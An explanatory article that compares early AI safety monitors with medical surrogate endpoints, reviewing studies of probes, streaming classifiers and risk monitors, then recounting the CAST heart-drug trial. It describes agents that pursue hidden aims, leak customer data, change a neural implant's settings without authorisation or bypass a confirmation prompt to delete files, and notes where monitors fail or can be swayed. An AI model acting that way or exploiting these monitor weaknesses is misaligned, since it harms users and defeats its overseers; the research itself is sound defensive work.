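# Validating early safety monitors for AI the way medicine validates surrogate endpoints

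## What is an early safety monitor, and how does it resemble a surrogate endpoint?

An early safety monitor is a program that reads the first part of an AI system's work on a task and estimates how likely the work is to end in harm, while someone can still step in. Medicine also relies on early measurements. Researchers testing a blood-pressure drug can measure a fall in blood pressure long before enough patients have had strokes to show whether the drug prevents them. A measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a *surrogate endpoint*. Since the late 1980s, statisticians and doctors have worked out methods for deciding when such a substitution is safe. Monitors raise the same question of when a good early score justifies a conclusion about how the work will end.

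Many of these monitors watch agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps by calling tools such as a database or an email service. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches an internal database for customer records, reads customers' emails, which contain personal details, and saves the data to a working file. It then sends the summary through an external email service, and the message also includes raw customer data. Each of the four steps looks reasonable by itself, so a monitor that checked them one at a time would probably approve them all.

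A monitor that checks the run after the third step can use only a search, some reading and a saved file as evidence. It can detect that the agent now holds personal data. It can't determine whether the agent will send anything outside the company, or whether the message will contain the records or only a summary, because none of that has happened yet. Many harmless runs look the same up to this point.

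So the monitor can offer only a probability. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. It uses these to assign the run one of five risk levels, the highest of which is an actual violation. It then estimates the chance of a violation within the next five steps, based on how earlier runs moved between levels. Reading sensitive data and then writing it to a file normally puts a run at the second-lowest level, "mild". In communication tasks, a run at that level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, but in debugging and system administration the chance was below 5% from any level.

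A *run* is one complete trajectory of an AI system, either an agent's sequence of steps or one generated text with its reasoning. The *prefix* is the part of the run that has happened by the time the run is judged. A *monitor* reads the prefix and scores it, and may be a second language model, a trained classifier or a fixed rule. A *flag* is a score above the alarm threshold. The *final outcome* is whether the run, if nobody stops it, ends in the harm that matters. Once somebody stops a run, nobody can observe how it would have ended.

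How much a monitor can learn from a prefix depends on where the harm comes from. In the customer-data run, the agent's aims may be harmless and the leak may be an accident at the fourth step, so the monitor has to forecast an event. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 runs in which the harmful runs have a hidden objective from the start. The prefix always stops before the first openly unethical step, so the monitor has to infer the agent's purpose from steps that may look ordinary. In one example, an agent publishes admissions criteria, revises the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with faculty, all to prepare covertly for pre-selecting candidates with ties to particular professors.

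The final outcome can also be hard to measure. Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled most steps with rules about which tool ran after which data, and the rules don't take the email's contents into account. An agent that removed every personal detail before sending would still count as a violator, so their outcome is itself a stand-in for an actual leak. All 100 of their communication runs count as violations, and they acknowledge that the labels may inflate that figure.

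### Surrogate and true endpoints

An endpoint is what a clinical trial measures to judge a treatment. The true endpoint is what patients care about: how they feel, how they function and whether they survive. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of these things. Researchers expect it to predict a treatment's benefit to patients, based on earlier trials, population studies or knowledge of the disease.

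The standard example is blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke, which is also the example in FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. A trial that counts strokes has to be large and long. But many trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) lowers the risk of stroke, so the maker of a new drug can run a smaller, quicker trial that measures only blood pressure. Surrogates are common, and between 2010 and 2012 the FDA approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of one. The evidence for blood pressure is unusually extensive. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants and found that a fall of 5 mm Hg cut the risk of stroke by 13%.

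People with high blood pressure have more strokes, but that correlation alone would not have been enough to make blood pressure a surrogate endpoint for stroke. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) requires that a surrogate correlate strongly with the true endpoint and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate fully capture its net effect on the true endpoint. Correlates often fail to meet the second requirement. For example, one class of drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks but tripled the death rate.

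*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) already applies this framework to products that run on language models. Its early measurement is a score on an offline test rather than a monitor's score, and each change to the product corresponds to one trial. The correspondence for monitors is as follows, where a *system change* is any change to the AI system, such as new training, a new prompt or a new model version.

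| Medicine | Example | AI monitoring | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A person with high blood pressure | Run | One attempt at the customer-feedback task |
| Treatment | A new tablet | System change | A new prompt that warns about personal data |
| Surrogate endpoint | Blood pressure | Monitor's score on the prefix | Risk score after three steps |
| True endpoint | Stroke | Final outcome | Customer data leaves the company |
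| Trial | Chance decides who gets the tablet and who gets a placebo | Randomised comparison of two system versions | Chance decides which tasks go to the old prompt and which to the new |

### Three uses of one score

The least demanding use of a monitor is ranking. Suppose a company's agents complete thousands of runs a day and its staff can read fifty. The monitor scores the runs, and staff read the highest-scoring ones first. Almost the only requirement is that harmful runs score higher than harmless ones more often than not. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group would call such a measurement a *prognostic biomarker*, one used to identify how likely an event is in people who already have the condition.

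Even here risk is not quite the right thing to sort by. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) treats the problem as a queue with a fixed budget, in which every wrong answer below the cutoff stays unreviewed. A moderately risky error that review can readily act on may deserve a place ahead of a riskier one that it can do little about. (The benchmark simulates this; it makes no claim about how human reviewers behave.)

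A second use of a monitor is to trigger a response, such as stopping the run, undoing a step or adding a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this use in Claude Code, a coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they execute. If it flags one, the software blocks the action, gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control goes back to the human. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode has been the default for most paying individual users and small teams since August 2026.

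Even when flags are accurate, a response to them is justified only if fewer runs end in harm when flags trigger the response than when they do not, since a blocked agent might reach the same harm by another route. The consequences of a false alarm also matter. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry; Anthropic remarks that the same error rate would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session. The corresponding medical terms are *predictive biomarker*, which identifies people who are more likely than others to benefit from or be harmed by a particular treatment, and *clinical utility*, which means that using a test leads to a net improvement in health.

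The most demanding use of the score is to substitute it for final outcomes when comparing two versions of a system, and only in this use is it a surrogate endpoint in the strict sense. Suppose a developer adds a warning about personal data to the prompt and runs the old and new versions on the same kind of task. The average risk score after three steps falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and the developer concludes that the new version is safer. That conclusion could be wrong even if the monitor is good at identifying dangerous runs. The new prompt might make the agent skip the working file, which lowers the score, while the agent still emails the raw records as before.

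To rule that out, the developer needs a history of earlier system changes in which shifts in the score went along with shifts in actual harm. Schultzberg makes the same demand of test scores, and points out that the usual validation, which checks whether an automated judge agrees with human labels on single outputs, does not supply it. (The technical names are individual-level surrogacy for prediction from one run to the next, and trial-level surrogacy for prediction from one system change to the next.)

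For this reason, regulators approve a tool for a specific use. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines a tool's *context of use* as a full statement of how and for what purpose people will use it, and calls the tool "fit-for-purpose" if its level of validation is sufficient for that use.

### Where the analogy is loose

A surrogate endpoint is used to judge a treatment from averages over many patients, while a monitor is mostly used to act on a single run as it happens. This changes which errors matter. If a monitor makes mistakes equally often on two versions of a system, the measured difference between their averages shrinks but keeps its direction, as Schultzberg shows for automated judges. If its accuracy differs between the versions, the difference can reverse direction. When a monitor acts on a single run, its errors can't average out, and each one is a missed leak or a spoiled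 task. Blood pressure is used in both ways. A doctor who prescribes tablets after a high reading is acting on an individual, and a regulator who approves the tablets because readings fell is using a surrogate.

Another difference is that a monitor that is itself a language model can be swayed by the text an agent produces, whereas a blood-pressure cuff can't be persuaded by a patient. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from what the classifier reads, so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot influence its decision. AI researchers do have one advantage over doctors, because they can restart a system many times from the same prefix and count how often each outcome follows.

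### Statistical terms

*Random assignment* means that chance decides which patient gets which treatment, or which task goes to which system version. The groups then differ only by luck and by the treatment. Anthropic published a comparison without random assignment. Among coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so users or their employers had chosen the mode. People who keep manual approval on may be doing riskier work, which could explain some unknown part of the gap.

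The *relative risk* is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, here 2.4/6.3, or about 0.38. A value of 1 means no difference. A *hazard ratio* is similar, but it compares the rates at which events occur over time among people who have not yet had one. Adler and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 0.91 for major cardiovascular events per 5 mm Hg of reduction in people with no earlier cardiovascular disease, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.89 to 0.94. This means that each 5 mm Hg of reduction went with a 9% lower event rate.

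*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the simplest case, *R-squared* is the square of the correlation and gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, treated each of 18 trials as one point, with the difference in blood pressure on one axis and the relative reduction in strokes on the other. R-squared was 0.64 for diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) and 0.41 for systolic pressure. Blood pressure is medicine's model surrogate, yet differences in systolic pressure left more than half of the variation in stroke benefit unexplained. Lassere and colleagues could not estimate how far blood pressure would have to fall to predict fewer deaths with confidence.

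The remaining terms describe how well a monitor sorts single runs. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The *detection rate*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the *miss rate* is the share that it lets through. Lowering either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate tends to raise the other. The first, quick stage of Anthropic's classifier blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Adding a slower second stage cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

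A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false flags if harm is rare. *PreAct-Bench* gives an example of 100 user queries, 8 of them malicious, and a detector that is right 90% of the time on both malicious and harmless queries. It flags about 7 malicious queries and about 9 harmless ones, so its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 44%.

*AUROC* summarises a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. To calculate it, evaluators vary the threshold from low to high (Dhodapkar and Pishori go from 0.05 to 0.95), plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting, and take the area under the full curve. The result equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC suits monitors used to rank runs,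 but it doesn't show how many flags will be false at the threshold someone actually sets.

*F1* does depend on a threshold. It combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and it shifts with the proportion of harmful cases in the test: the 90% detector above scores 0.90 if half the cases are harmful and 0.59 if 8% are. When half the cases are harmful, a monitor that flags everything still gets an F1 of 0.667, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The smallest general-purpose model in *PreAct-Bench*, where harmful and harmless runs come in pairs, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same as a monitor that flags every run.

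## How well do current monitors predict harm from an unfinished run?

On most published tests, monitors predict harm better than chance, but their scores are hard to compare. Some monitors made their predictions after processing a fifth of a run, and others after processing all of it. Researchers have also used very different final outcomes, from a crash in a driving simulator to an ending that a language model was prompted to write.

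### Probes on a model's activations

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A *probe* is a small classifier that computes a probability from activations. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models harmful requests from three safety benchmarks and trained probes to predict from the reasoning whether the answer would comply or refuse. Their probe is a logistic regression on activations taken at the end of a sentence of reasoning and compressed to 50 numbers.

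The text of the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer would be harmful. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it should not help, then helped anyway. On one benchmark, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored an F1 of 69 out of 100. A language model that read the same reasoning as text scored 52, and guessing in proportion to the base rate scored 27. Seven graduate students tried a sample of 60 cases and averaged between 52 and 57. Those who had 100 labelled examples did no better than those who had none.

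The probe also worked before the reasoning was complete. Its F1 rose almost linearly, from about 50 when it had seen none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 when it had seen all of it. The rise was similar for larger models in the same family but flattened out for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction takes about half of the reasoning. Their F1 treats a safe answer as the positive class, so it measures how well the probe finds refusals, not the share of harmful answers it detects. Harmful answers made up as much as three quarters of the data.

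*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes a similar readout for agents, called TACIT. It feeds the record of a run (instructions, tool descriptions, messages, actions and results) through a separate small model and classifies that model's activations. It therefore works even when the agent's own internals are inaccessible. The best version combines many layers and reached a mean macro-F1 of 86.2 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the best existing *guard model*, a language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. *Macro-F1* is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding harmful runs and one for finding harmless ones.

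That lead shrank when Jiao and Anderson trained TACIT on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth. TACIT's mean fell to 65.7, against 61.1 for the guard model. On one benchmark, TraceSafe, it fell from 86.5 to 48.3, slightly worse than chance. These figures are all for complete runs. Jiao and Anderson scored prefixes only in a case study of two runs, so the 86.2 is weak evidence of how well TACIT would do halfway through a run.

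### Screening text token by token

A chatbot's answer can do harm before it is finished. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor, a classifier that runs alongside the chatbot's model and scores each new token based on the request and the text so far. It stops the answer once it has scored a set number of tokens, k, as harmful.

Most moderation classifiers learn from complete texts and do badly on fragments. When Li and colleagues applied an ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier to progressively longer prefixes of answers, its macro-F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.79, and it flagged more than a third of the benign answers. The researchers trained their own monitor on labels for single words as well as whole answers, and added a penalty for cases where it judged an answer harmful but none of its tokens harmful. This makes the scores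 of early tokens reflect information about the whole answer.

The three versions of the monitor scored between 0.956 and 0.979. On average they stopped a harmful answer after 18% of its tokens, and they caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10%. Raising k from its lowest to its highest setting increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

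Much of this prediction is detection of harm that has already begun. About a third of the words in the harmful answers are labeled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly, so the first fifth of an answer usually contains some. Stopping the answer there still withholds most of a set of instructions. Stopping at the first sign of harm would help less with an agent, whose first harmful step may be an email that can't be unsent.

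### Predictions from earlier runs

A Markov chain gives the probability of moving from one state to another in a single step, assuming that only the current state matters. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these probabilities for their five risk levels from 285 runs. A run at the "mild" level had a 0.74 probability of staying there at the next step, a 0.13 probability of rising to "elevated" and a 0.13 probability of reaching a violation. From "elevated", the probability of a violation at the next step was 0.07. The probability that a mild run reaches a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07), or about 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.46 for five steps.

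The working monitor has a separate table for each of four task categories and raises a flag when the five-step probability passes a threshold. On 72 test runs, it flagged 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and 4 of the 34 harmless runs (11.8%), with 3.7 steps of warning on average. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of harmless runs. Showing that model the three most recent actions raised both rates. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few test runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the working monitor's false-alarm rate runs from 5% to 27%.

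Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, apply the same mathematics to states that they define by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Their monitor raises an alarm when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. They tested its predictions in a driving simulator, on seven scenarios chosen because they lead to traffic violations or collisions. The monitor gave a warning before every violation. At the least strict threshold it raised no false alarms, and its longest average warning was 15.84 seconds. At that same threshold, however, three of the seven scenarios had average warnings of 0.77, 0.34 and 0.01 seconds, too short for a human driver to use. The driving software combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model, so the result carries over to language-model agents only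 by analogy. (With household agents that do run on a language model, Wang and colleagues also tested interventions, and re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65%.)

Both of these methods need an expert to choose the states. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to learn them instead. The network updates a running summary after each step and estimates the probability that the agent will fail within the next H steps. It learns only from records of past runs and whether each one passed or failed. These records cover four benchmarks and 39 underlying language models.

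Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs should trigger it. At that threshold, recall ranged from 56.1% to 93.0% across the benchmarks. With the horizon H set to 3, the network learns to recognise runs that are about to fail. With a longer horizon, it also has to treat much earlier prefixes as risky, including many that still look like the start of a success. Warnings come sooner, but the targets are noisier. On some benchmarks the monitor caught fewer failures as H grew, while on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, recall rose slowly.

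Recall alone can be misleading because it doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. Two older methods caught between 81% and 100% of failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, when little could still be saved. On the study's measure of lead time, the older methods averaged between 0.03 and 0.12, while PrefixGuard averaged between 0.15 and 0.39.

### Hidden aims and the moment to interrupt

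The agents in these studies mostly had no plan to do harm. *PreAct-Bench* covers agents that do, and its prefixes stop before anything openly unethical has happened. People who read each full prefix averaged an F1 of 0.907. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.774, and three guard models scored between 0.18 and 0.26.

Flagging every run would score 0.667 on this evenly balanced benchmark, and the probe scores only 0.11 higher. The guard models score far below 0.667 because they flag very little. Judging by their scores, they caught between about a tenth and a sixth of the harmful runs. They were trained to recognise harmful content, and these prefixes contain almost none.

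General-purpose models did better than the guard models. GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.852, but it had also written the runs. Gemma3-27B was second, at 0.839. Letting the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering usually lowered their scores, by 0.21 for the largest model. When reasoning, they tended to assess each step separately or to take formal procedure as a sign of good faith. The human score is somewhat inflated, since the researchers removed raters whose F1 was below 0.3, and the remaining raters agreed only moderately. Monitors scored higher as the share of the prefix they saw rose from 40% to 100%.

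A warning can also come too soon. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks the turn in each of 1,139 runs when the first sign of risk appears and the turn when continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, the first sign is a tag that identifies some files as critical assets, and the second marked turn is when the agent bypasses the confirmation prompt and deletes them in bulk. A monitor reads each run turn by turn and decides each time whether to let it continue.

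Sun and colleagues tested 16 language models as monitors. GPT-4o did best, interrupting between the two points and naming the right type of risk in 40.74% of runs, compared with an average of 28%. GPT-4o had also produced the first draft of the labels for the two points, which may have helped its score. The common error was to interrupt before any sign of risk had appeared, which the average model did in 46.61% of runs. Late interruptions were rare, at under 1%.

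Every run in *PASTABench* leads to a hazard, so the benchmark cannot measure how often these models would interrupt a run that was going to end well. The high rate of premature stops suggests they would do so often. Many of the models seem to have reacted to alarming words. When Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones, the open-weight models lost most of their ability to intervene in time, while the leading closed models kept theirs. Stronger models released since both benchmarks were run may do better.

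### Where the final outcomes came from

To score a monitor, researchers need to know how each run ended and whether the outcome was harmful. The eight studies determined this in different ways.

| Study | How the run reached its end | What settled whether it was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | The model answered after its full reasoning, or after reasoning that the researchers had cut short | Each benchmark's automated judge |
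| Li and colleagues | A language model wrote a complete answer | Labels from an existing dataset, or a majority vote of three moderation tools |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | An agent acted in a simulated workplace | Rules about tools and file types, with a language model for unclear steps |
| Wang and colleagues | A car drove on in a simulator | The violation or collision itself |
| Huang and colleagues | An agent worked until it stopped | The benchmark's check on whether the task succeeded |
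| Jiao and Anderson | Complete runs, some recorded and some constructed | Each benchmark's own labels, including program checks in AgentDojo |
| *PreAct-Bench* | GPT-5-mini wrote the whole run | The hidden objective in the script |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 acted out a run designed to reach a hazard | Two language models, then human checkers |

Scripted endings differ most from what a monitor has to predict in use. A real agent might continue from the same prefix in several ways, some harmful and some not, but each prefix in *PreAct-Bench* has only one ending, which the writer planned in advance. A good score means that the monitor can recognise traces of that plan in the text. It is unknown whether real agents with hidden aims leave the same traces, and the researchers acknowledge that their synthetic runs may make the task look easier or harder than it is.

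Chan and colleagues came closer to a real continuation, since an actual model produced every answer. To get enough data, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from there. The label for a short prefix therefore describes what the model does when it has to stop thinking early, which may differ from what it would have done with more time. When they tested for this, probes trained on such labels could predict the answer given after up to 50 more sentences of reasoning, and did so better than probes trained specifically to look ahead. They infer that the answer is often settled early in the reasoning.

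When an automated judge supplies the labels, a monitor that makes the same mistakes as the judge is scored as correct. Li and colleagues used moderation tools to label the answers they generated themselves, so their monitor may have partly learned how those tools behave.

Huang and colleagues avoid most of these problems by letting agents finish and checking the result. But they check whether the task succeeded, and an agent can complete a task by breaking the rules. They examined this in 359 customer-service runs for an online shop, using five rules on matters such as refunds and exchanges. Agents broke at least one rule in 21 of the 265 successful runs and in 19 of the 94 failures. Even a monitor that predicted failure perfectly would have missed more than half of the runs in which an agent broke a rule.

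### Is the score about the request or the conduct?

If some requests end in harm more often than others, a monitor can predict harm from the request alone. The clearest sign of this is in Jiao and Anderson's case study, where a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant and the agent changes the stimulation without authorisation. TACIT's score was 0.81 on the patient's question alone, already above its threshold. It fell to 0.63 when the agent read reports of headaches and muscle twitching, then rose to 0.90 when the agent changed the settings. A monitor with a fixed threshold would have stopped the run before the agent did anything. Jiao and Anderson point out that the same early evidence also appears in runs that end in a refusal.

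One run is weak evidence, but the other studies allow a rougher check of how well the request alone predicts harm. In Chan and colleagues' test, the probe had an F1 of about 50 before the model had done any reasoning. All of their requests were harmful, so the probe must have been detecting which kinds of harmful request the model tends to refuse. Including the reasoning raised F1 by another 25 to 30 points.

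In Li and colleagues' dataset, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers followed harmful prompts, compared with 6,091 of the 16,245 benign answers. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt, without reading the answer, would therefore have a macro-F1 of about 0.78. The Streaming Content Monitor scores at least 0.956, which is clearly better, but its gain over this rule is much smaller than its gain over guessing.

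Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor may separate harmful from harmless runs no better than the type of task does. Violations occurred in all 100 of their communication runs and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 runs that involved debugging or system administration. Over all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the outset would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 harmless runs (11.7%). On its 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of harmless runs. Its Markov chain may still help to choose when to step in.

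The way to rule out this explanation is to compare runs that share a request. *PreAct-Bench* does so by giving each harmful run a harmless twin with the same task, and the better monitors still score well above 0.667. Jiao and Anderson assembled 258 pairs of complete runs in which the scenario, the tools and the simulated user were the same but only one agent produced harmful content. A simple readout from a small model's activations ranked the harmful run higher in 73% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. In another 180 pairs, the only difference was that someone had stripped information from the description of the tool the agent called. There the readout was right in 98% of pairs, while the guard models' own verdicts were no better than chance. So activations do carry information about conduct. It is weaker for harmful content than the headline scores imply, and these pairs tested complete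 runs, not prefixes. (A score that depends mostly on the request is also of little help in comparing two systems that receive the same requests.)

### When harm is rare

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, 36 of the monitor's 40 flags were correct, partly because more than half of the runs were harmful. Harm should be much rarer in ordinary use, which would lower the share of flags that are correct if the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. That share is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of runs that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

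If 1% of 10,000 runs were harmful, a monitor with the reported rates would flag about 95 of the 100 harmful runs and about 1,168 (11.8%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,263 flags, or 7.5%, would be correct. This share is uncertain because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. About 16% of flags would be correct if the false-alarm rate were 5%, the lower end of its confidence interval, and about 3% if it were 27%, the upper end.

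For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless runs, even with no false alarms, and this test had only 34. The dataset also had no harmless communication runs, so it can't show how often the monitor would flag one. A company whose agents mostly write emails could see a false-alarm rate far above the 11.8% measured here.

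The same calculation applies to the other monitors. The largest version of the Streaming Content Monitor flags 2.3% of benign answers and catches 97% of harmful ones, so at a base rate of 1% about 30% of its flags would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* recalculated its results assuming that 8% of runs are harmful. It required that a model miss at most 25% of harmful runs and that at least 70% of its flags be correct, and no model in the main comparison met both conditions. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the harmful runs. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong.

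### Ranking, stopping and comparing

Even if only 7.5% of flags are correct, they can help staff decide which runs to read. If 1% of runs are harmful, staff who read fifty random runs a day will find one harmful run every two days on average, while fifty flagged runs would contain about four. The evidence supports using monitors to rank runs for review, as long as the runs resemble those the monitor learned from. TACIT's fall on unfamiliar benchmarks shows that the advantage can shrink quickly, and Huang and colleagues have not tested PrefixGuard on new tasks or new agents. Future studies could also check whether sorting runs by type of task works as well for less money.

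The case for letting a monitor stop runs is much weaker. At the same base rate, about twelve of every thirteen stops would interrupt harmless work, and accuracy figures can't show whether the other stop would prevent any harm. Jiao and Anderson say that a proper test would need labels for individual steps and a measure of how much useful work is lost to interventions, but they leave that test to future work. Until someone has run it on a given monitor, the monitor's flags justify only responses that do little harm when the flag is wrong, such as asking the user to confirm an action.

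None of the eight studies checks whether a difference in monitor scores between two versions of a system matches a difference in harm, so they don't support using monitors to compare versions. Dhodapkar and Pishori come closest, with 19 runs by Claude Haiku and 182 by Claude Sonnet on the same scenarios. Both models committed violations in 60% of data-handling runs and in all communication runs, and almost never in the other two categories. The models differed so little in harm that the comparison could not have shown whether the monitor would detect a difference.

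## Why did drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increase deaths?

In the 1980s, doctors knew that a certain kind of extra heartbeat predicted death after a heart attack. They prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, believing that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. A developer might rely on a monitor's score in much the same way to compare two versions of a system. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested the doctors' belief in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987 and counted deaths.

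### What doctors knew before the trial

In a premature ventricular beat, one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts before it has had time to fill. *Do ventricular arrhythmias and left ventricular dysfunction predict mortality in patients after myocardial infarction?* (Bigger et al., 1984) studied 766 heart attack patients at nine hospitals. After adjustment for how well the heart pumped, patients with three or more premature beats an hour died at twice the rate of those with fewer than one. These beats could plausibly cause death, because one can set off ventricular fibrillation, a disordered electrical rhythm that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart back to normal.

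According to *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, drugs could satisfactorily control about 90% of frequent or repetitive extra heartbeats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of the most popular of these drugs. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also widely prescribed them for benign extra beats. Advertisements in medical journals played down the risk that the drugs could cause dangerous rhythms.

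Nobody had shown that suppressing irregular heartbeats kept patients alive. Earlier trials of these drugs had found no statistically significant effect on mortality. Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, lists the possible reasons: the trials used the wrong drugs, they enrolled too few patients or the wrong ones, or treating the arrhythmia makes no difference to mortality. The pilot study showed that researchers could recruit patients and adjust their doses, but its 502 patients were too few to measure an effect on deaths.

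### The trial

Patients could join CAST between six days and two years after a heart attack if a portable recorder picked up at least six extra beats an hour and their hearts pumped less strongly than normal. The extra beats could cause no more than mild symptoms.

Each patient then went through an open-label phase, in which doctor and patient both knew which drug the patient was taking. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could continue only if they tolerated the drug and it cut extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Of 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 (75%) qualified. The trial then randomly assigned each of them to stay on the drug that had worked or take a matching placebo.

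If suppressing extra beats saved lives, this design should have made the benefit easier to see. In an ordinary trial, patients whose extra beats don't respond to the drug dilute any benefit, but in CAST everyone in the drug group had already responded. Patients who reacted badly in the first weeks had also dropped out before the comparison began.

The open-label phase could also have misled anyone who looked at it without a placebo group. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress later had fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, with a relative risk of 0.59. The first group seems to have been at lower risk to begin with, but a doctor who compared only treated patients with one another might well have credited the drug.

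In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the interim data and found 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo after a mean of ten months. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, a relative risk of about 2.4, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. (DeMets and colleagues' "tripled" is a little high for all deaths.)

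| Cause of death | On encainide or flecainide | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The arrhythmia deaths are the most damaging to the original reasoning, because they are the deaths that suppression was supposed to prevent.

### How the drugs may have killed

The investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know the mechanism. The leading suspicion is that the drugs themselves provoked fatal rhythms through re-entry, in which an electrical signal circles a loop of heart muscle and keeps setting it off. Lane and Tinker (2017) explain in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* that the signal can keep circling only if its wavelength is shorter than the loop. The wavelength is the signal's speed multiplied by the time the muscle needs to recover before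 it can fire again.

Encainide and flecainide slow the signal by blocking the sodium channels that carry it. Suppose the signal travels at 50 cm a second and the muscle needs 0.3 seconds to recover. The wavelength, which is the distance the signal travels during that recovery, is 15 cm, so the signal can't keep circling a 10 cm loop around a scar. If a drug halves the speed, the wavelength drops to 7.5 cm and the signal can circle. Flecainide also lengthens the recovery time, which increases the wavelength, so the outcome depends on how much the drug slows the signal in a given patient's heart.

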